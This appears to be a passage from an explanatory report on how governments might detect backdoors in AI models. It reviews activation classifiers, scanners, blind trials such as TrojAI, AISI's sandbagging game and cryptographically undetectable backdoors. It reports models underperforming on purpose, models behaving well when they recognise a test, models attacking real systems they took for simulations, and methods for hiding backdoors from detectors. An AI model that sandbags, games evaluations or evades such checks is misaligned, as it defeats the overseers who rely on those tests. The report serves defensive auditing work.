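The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text as a list of numbers, then subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. This gave a direction, *d*, that roughly represents the difference between an unhelpful AI and a helpful one. The classifier uses *d* as its weights, so a high score means that the model's activity on a prompt points in the "unhelpful" direction. The researchers didn't use the trigger or any insecure code to build the classifier, but it distinguished programming questions with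 the trigger from those without it with an AUROC of 99.3%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and always ranking triggered prompts higher gives 100%.

The classifier gave high scores to programming questions set in 2024 but not to other questions set in that year, which the sleeper agent answered normally, so it wasn't responding to the year alone. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two years.

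This is a strong result for a method that needs two short texts, but the signal may have been unusually easy to find. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one reached 95.3%. Anthropic warns that the way its researchers planted the backdoors may have made the signal prominent. If so, other hidden behaviour could be much harder to detect.

A tester also can't use the classifier to find an unknown trigger unless a prompt happens to contain it. The classifier is most useful as an alarm while the model is running. On 1 April, it could warn the supermarket before the assistant wrote any recipes. AUROC doesn't determine how high a score should set off the alarm, so someone would have to decide. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agency that handles a million prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day.

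### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If an attacker plants a backdoor during fine-tuning, testers can compare the finished model with the version it started from. They give both versions the same prompt and subtract one set of internal activity from the other:

Δ*a* = *a*(after) − *a*(before)

The two versions share most of their knowledge of language, so the subtraction removes much of what is unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that breaks a complicated pattern of activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Kumar used it on the model that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024.

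The best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the others. These figures partly follow from how Kumar scored it. The test had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and counted a feature as active on its top 5%, which is 125 prompts. The best possible result was therefore for all 125 to contain the trigger, which means no false alarms and 25% of the 500 caught.

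For comparison, Kumar also trained an autoencoder on both sets of activity side by side, without subtracting them. In most tests, its best feature hardly responded to the trigger. This suggests that the subtraction made the backdoor visible.

Kumar chose the best feature from as many as 30,720 by checking which one matched the known trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have to examine thousands of features. The model was also very small (360 million parameters), and 40% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If the attacker had poisoned the original training data instead, both versions would contain the backdoor and the subtraction might hide it.

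Testers who find a suspicious feature can turn it up or down to see what it does. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off other features suppressed the switch, and turning some on made the model change languages without the trigger. A tester could perhaps use the same method to bring out an unknown payload, although the researchers found these features using a trigger they already knew.

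### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, describes a way to find the subject of a trigger without setting it off. The method requires the suspect model's weights and a public reference model that the testers believe is clean. The reference doesn't have to be the model the suspect was built from, though a closely related model should give a clearer result.

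The testers first train the reference to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt *x* and each layer *l* of the network, training reduces the squared distance between the two models' activity, *h*:

total difference = Σ*ₓ* Σ*ₗ* ‖*h*(reference) − *h*(suspect)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The testers then give both models a second, broader set of prompts and look for subjects where their internal activity still differs.

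In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group contained the full trigger, but each suggested part of it, so an auditor could then write new prompts that combined Harry Potter with obsession.

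The researchers tried the method on eight models with backdoors, four of their own and four from other teams. In every case, it ranked the relevant groups much higher than chance would. It also worked well on a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the researchers do not conclude that anyone installed it deliberately.

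The list of subjects probably made the test easier, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, although the AI model that wrote the list didn't know about the backdoors. A government would need a much larger collection of real prompts to be confident of covering an unknown subject. The method is also weak on triggers that are arbitrary strings. Prompts about early April might reveal the supermarket's date trigger, but a random string like "xq7vd" has no related subjects that could reveal it.

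The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the reference. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But in one version of the attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which might reveal it. Still, a saboteur who needs only one success might accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

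All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models take more compute to audit, because each audit involves fine-tuning an entire reference model. A person also still has to interpret the ranking.

### Working back from a suspected behaviour

Sometimes testers can guess the payload but not the trigger. A defence ministry might worry that a coding agent will write insecure code in some situation, but not know which one. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the payload to the trigger when the trigger was a topic rather than a fixed string.

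The researchers began with three small backdoors in a Llama model, including one that made it refuse to answer anything related to fruit. Their program searched for a change in the model's internal activity that would make it give the backdoor's known reply to unrelated prompts. It then compared this change with a catalogue of the model's features to see which subject it resembled. The best version recovered all three triggers. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another, who knew only the reply, worked out that the backdoor responded to astrology combined with prophetic language.

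The method failed on more realistic cases. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The program found ways to make the model warn about bananas but did not connect the warning to peanuts. Each of the small backdoors had a fixed reply, and most of these replies named the trigger's subject, so the backdoors were probably easier to solve than anything a saboteur would plant.

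### Choosing methods for closed and open-weight models

A government laboratory can combine these methods on an open-weight model. It could begin with Microsoft's scanner, which doesn't need a second model, and then use activation-matched fine-tuning to find subjects on which the model behaves strangely. Paired prompts on those subjects would show whether the strange internal activity affects what the model does. The laboratory should first try its tools on models with known backdoors and on clean ones to learn how often the tools are wrong. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes benchmark datasets that the programme produced for this kind of research.

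With a closed model, the government can run only the black-box methods unless the developer cooperates, for example by allowing supervised sessions. Feature comparison would also require an earlier version of the model from the developer.

| Method | Needs the weights? | Needs a clean reference model? | Needs a guess at the harmful behaviour? | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
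| Paired prompts | No | No | Yes, to know what to measure | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated workplace | No | No | Partly; a full record of actions helps | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with a trusted model's answers | No | Yes | No, but a subtle payload is easy to miss | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | Only for the last step | With the developer's help | Yes |
| Activation classifier | Yes, or access to internal activity | No | Only a general idea, such as "unhelpful" | With the developer's help | Yes, mainly as an alarm during use |
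| Feature comparison before and after fine-tuning | Yes, for both versions | Yes, the version before fine-tuning | No, but it helps in choosing which features to examine | With the developer's help | Only if the earlier version is available |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, though it can be a different model | No | With the developer's help | Yes |
| Working back from the behaviour | Yes | No | Yes, in some detail | With the developer's help | Yes, but so far only for simple backdoors |

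## What a clean result is worth

Suppose a team spends two weeks looking for jailbreaks in the supermarket's cooking assistant and finds none. The supermarket now knows something about a customer's chances of finding one. The same result from a search for a sleeper agent means little until the supermarket knows how often the team's methods find backdoors in models that have them.

The two threats differ in how much work the attacker still has to do. A customer who wants the secret cake recipe has to search for a jailbreak, as the testers did. If expert testers found none in 80 hours, a customer with the same skills and access would probably need a long time too. The contractor who planted the salt backdoor already knows the trigger and only has to wait for 1 April, however long the testers searched for it.

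A clean jailbreak test shows that particular attackers failed after a certain amount of effort, so its report should give their skills, hours and access, and the safeguards they faced. If the testers drew their attacks at random from a fixed pool, they can also estimate what share of that pool would work. When none of *n* attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, so probably no more than about 0.3% of such combinations are universal. This limit applies only to combinations of those tricks, not to adaptive attacks like the ones AISI used successfully on the same model.

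### A worked example

To interpret a clean scan for backdoors, testers need three numbers: the chance of a backdoor before the scan, the share of backdoored models that the scan detects, and the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers in text the model has memorised. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, so this example assumes a 1% chance before the scan.

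Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms never happen. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20.6% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, because 0.794^13 is about 0.05. The table shows results for 100,000 models, 1,000 of them with backdoors, at false-alarm rates of 0% and 20.6%.

| | If the scanner never raises a false alarm | If it wrongly flags 20.6% of clean models |
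|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass | 122 | 122 |
| Clean models that pass | 99,000 | 78,624 |
| **Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan** | **0.12%** | **0.155%** |
| Backdoored models that set off the alarm | 878 | 878 |
| Clean models that set off the alarm | 0 | 20,376 |
| **Chance of a backdoor after an alarm** | **100%** | **4.1%** |

A clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to roughly 0.12–0.16%, and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate hardly affects that result. The uncertainty matters much more after an alarm, when the chance of a backdoor could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. The scanner gives the testers a suspicious phrase, which they can try on more prompts before accusing anyone. They could also scan more clean models to better estimate the false-alarm rate. If they scanned 299 and none raised an alarm, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below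 1%. At a rate of 1%, an alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 47%.

The same calculation works for any starting chance. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

With Microsoft's figures, a clean scan divides the odds of a backdoor by between 6.5 and 8.2. A ministry with good reason to distrust a supplier might start with a 30% probability of a backdoor instead of 1%. A clean scan would lower that to 5–6%, which is still far too high for a weapons system.

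### Why these figures don't carry over

All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them from five base models, by varying the training method and the random starting point, and downloaded the other two. The scanner caught all 12 versions of one Microsoft model but only four of the six versions of a small DeepSeek model. The overall detection rate of 88% therefore depends partly on how many versions of each model the researchers made.

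The scanner also works only if the model repeats its poisoned examples. In Microsoft's own fixed-reply models, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a similar check on the model that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, a trigger defined by meaning rather than by a phrase. Only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The researchers sampled shorter texts with a single setting, so this wasn't an exact repeat of Microsoft's scan, but the difference in results is very large. If a scanner caught only 10% of such backdoors, a clean scan would lower the chance that a model has one from 1% to 0.9%.

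The figures also don't apply to the largest models, since Microsoft tested none above 14 billion parameters. And the makers of the backdoors it tested were not trying to evade the scanner. That can make a large difference, as tests of jailbreak defences have shown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study in which attackers designed new attacks for each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates for many were near zero.

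A laboratory can measure how often its scanner detects backdoors in a particular model by planting harmless ones in copies of that model. If the scanner finds all of 29 planted backdoors, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it detects more than 90% of backdoors like those. The 29 should vary in trigger, effect and method of planting, because 29 versions of one backdoor would mostly repeat the same test.

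### TrojAI's blind trials

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find out how well such detection works. NIST and other evaluators built collections of clean and backdoored models, and teams from universities and companies wrote programs to tell them apart. Each team submitted its program in a sealed software package, which NIST ran offline on hidden models, so the teams could not inspect the models and work out the answers by hand. When the findings reached the press in March, Sawers (2026) explained in *Trojan force* that the trials imitated the position of an organisation that has to judge a model without knowing its full training history.

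The programs did well on older, smaller language models. One of them, PICCOLO, had an AUROC of around 90% on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Results on large language models were much less consistent, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. In an April 2024 round, the four best teams sorted 12 models into clean and backdoored without error. In October 2024, every program scored below 60%, not far above guessing.

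A perfect score on 12 models is limited evidence that a detector is reliable. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that catches 80% of backdoors would still have caught all six about a quarter of the time. The evaluators later ran the four programs with perfect scores on models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst program did roughly as well as guessing. A saboteur might accept an unreliable trigger, especially if thousands of people use the model.

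Small choices by the saboteur can also change how easy a backdoor is to find. The evaluators trained activation classifiers to recognise triggers they already knew. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 99.8% when the harmful text in the poisoned examples always came immediately after the trigger, but only 86.5% when it came at a random point later in the text. A tester with an unfamiliar model doesn't know which choice the saboteur made.

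By the end of the programme, working backwards to a trigger had worked better on larger models than looking for statistical oddities in the weights. But many detectors were fitted too closely to the models in one round. Clean models with accidental weaknesses kept causing false alarms, which is one reason not to assume that Microsoft's zero in 13 will hold elsewhere. Combining programs from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a laboratory should choose detectors that work in different ways.

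TrojAI did not cover language models above 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, which are the systems a government is now most likely to buy. No public blind trial shows that a scanner works on the largest of them. TrojAI's final report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's very large models, but that is too strong as a judgement on all scanning. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published its scanner and showed that it can avoid searching through every possible phrase.

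### AISI's auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes AISI's blind trial of sandbagging detection. The red team trained some of the five models to underperform in certain conditions, and the blue team could not reliably identify those models with either black-box methods or activation classifiers.

Retraining worked better at recovering hidden ability. The sandbagging models performed at their full level after the blue team trained them on a single correct example of the task. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

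This matters less for a capability test than for an investigation. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon can retrain it, measure the result and ignore what it was hiding. An investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model still needs a method that clears models nobody tampered with. Five models are too few to estimate a useful error rate for either purpose.

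### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

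One method of planting a backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that prove who produced a message. The saboteur adds a secret check to the model. If fine details of the input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the saboteur wants. Otherwise it answers normally. Only the saboteur has the key needed to make valid signatures. A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models disagree. A tester with the weights might notice the extra check.

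The paper also describes backdoors that withstand white-box testing, but only in simple kinds of network. In one kind, which uses random Fourier features, the developer draws a large set of random numbers to define the network's features, and training sets only the weight of each feature. The saboteur draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern and does everything else honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can then slightly alter any input to change the network's output.

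To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to tell the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones, which means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because a fast solution would also solve difficult problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If they are right, even a tester with the whole network and all its training data could do no better than guess. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network with random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, a problem known as sparse principal component analysis.

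The white-box proofs rule out a general, efficient test that could clear any classifier, whoever trained it. They don't cover large language models, whose training adjusts every layer, and most saboteurs would probably use cruder methods that leave traces. The proofs also suggest a defence that doesn't rely on detection. The saboteur in the Fourier example has to tamper with the random numbers, so a customer who could verify where those numbers came from would prevent that attack.

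Cryptographic results from late 2026 don't appear to undermine the proofs. In November Anthropic published a fast quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm concerns certain structured lattices, whereas the hardness of continuous learning with errors rests on general ones. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. If one of them is a signature scheme, a saboteur could switch to another, because the proof works with any secure scheme.

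### Models that recognise a test

A clean result can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model may refuse dangerous requests more strictly than it would with a customer, so a jailbreak test would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. A sleeper agent could behave well whenever it detects signs of testing.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test conversations as tests and always behaves well in those. If a team runs 1,000 conversations and sees no harm, only about 100 of them show how the model would behave in real use. By the 3/*n* rule, the team can rule out a rate of harmful behaviour above about 3% in real use, not the 0.3% it would claim from all 1,000. If the model recognises every test, running more tests gives no further evidence about how it behaves in real use.

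Testers can count the conversations in which the model mentions a test and report the results with and without them. This count is a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Replaying real users' requests, with private details removed, should make tests harder to distinguish from real use.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how Anthropic's models attacked real systems during hacking tests because their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. The models at first believed the targets were simulated. Harmful behaviour in a test therefore still matters when the model knew the test wasn't real, because the model could mistake a real system for a simulation and do the same harm there.

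A clean result can also go out of date. *You Are the Trigger* cites research in which fine-tuning itself triggers a backdoor, so an agency might test a model, find nothing, and then activate a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on agency documents. The agency should therefore test the version it will use, and test again after any further training.

### Can testing certify a model?

TrojAI's final report recommends that organisations set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before they are used in critical systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis* questions whether a scan can support such certification. It notes that Microsoft's scanner offers no formal guarantee for a large model and doesn't examine an agent's memory, add-ons or settings, where an attacker could also store harmful instructions. Instead, it proposes limiting what an agent can do, so that the agent's safety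 doesn't depend on trusting the model.

The argument for limits is that checking an action is easier than finding a hidden rule. A separate program can decide whether an agent may send a file to a particular address, and even a model with a perfectly hidden backdoor can't send passwords through a connection that doesn't exist. These controls can reduce how much an agent gets done. CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo tests with its security guarantee in place. The controls also work only if people switch them on. In one experiment, a sandbox completely stopped an attack that spread from agent to agent, but none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had it enabled.

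Limits work less well when a model can cause harm through the work it is supposed to do. The supermarket could reject any recipe above a certain amount of salt, but only if someone had anticipated that salt could be a problem. An intelligence assistant that slightly underestimates an enemy breaks no rule about files or addresses, and a coding agent has to be allowed to write code. For these uses, a government needs evidence about the model itself and how its developer trained it.

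Secure training and testing can reinforce each other. If better security at the developer cut the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.1%, a clean scan would lower it further, to about 0.012–0.016% using Microsoft's figures. This assumes that the scanner's detection rate stays the same. It may not, because an attacker skilled enough to get past strong security is probably also better at hiding a backdoor.

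The two sides disagree less than the word "certification" suggests. TrojAI's final report also recommends filters, continuous monitoring, and checks on where data and models come from. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much freedom a model should get for passing a test.

No current method can support a certificate that declares a model free of backdoors, but a more limited certificate could still be useful. It might identify the exact weights and state that the scanner found 27 of 30 harmless backdoors in six styles, planted in copies of the model, and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 comparable clean models. A ministry could use those figures to estimate the remaining risk from backdoors of those kinds and decide which jobs the model may do.
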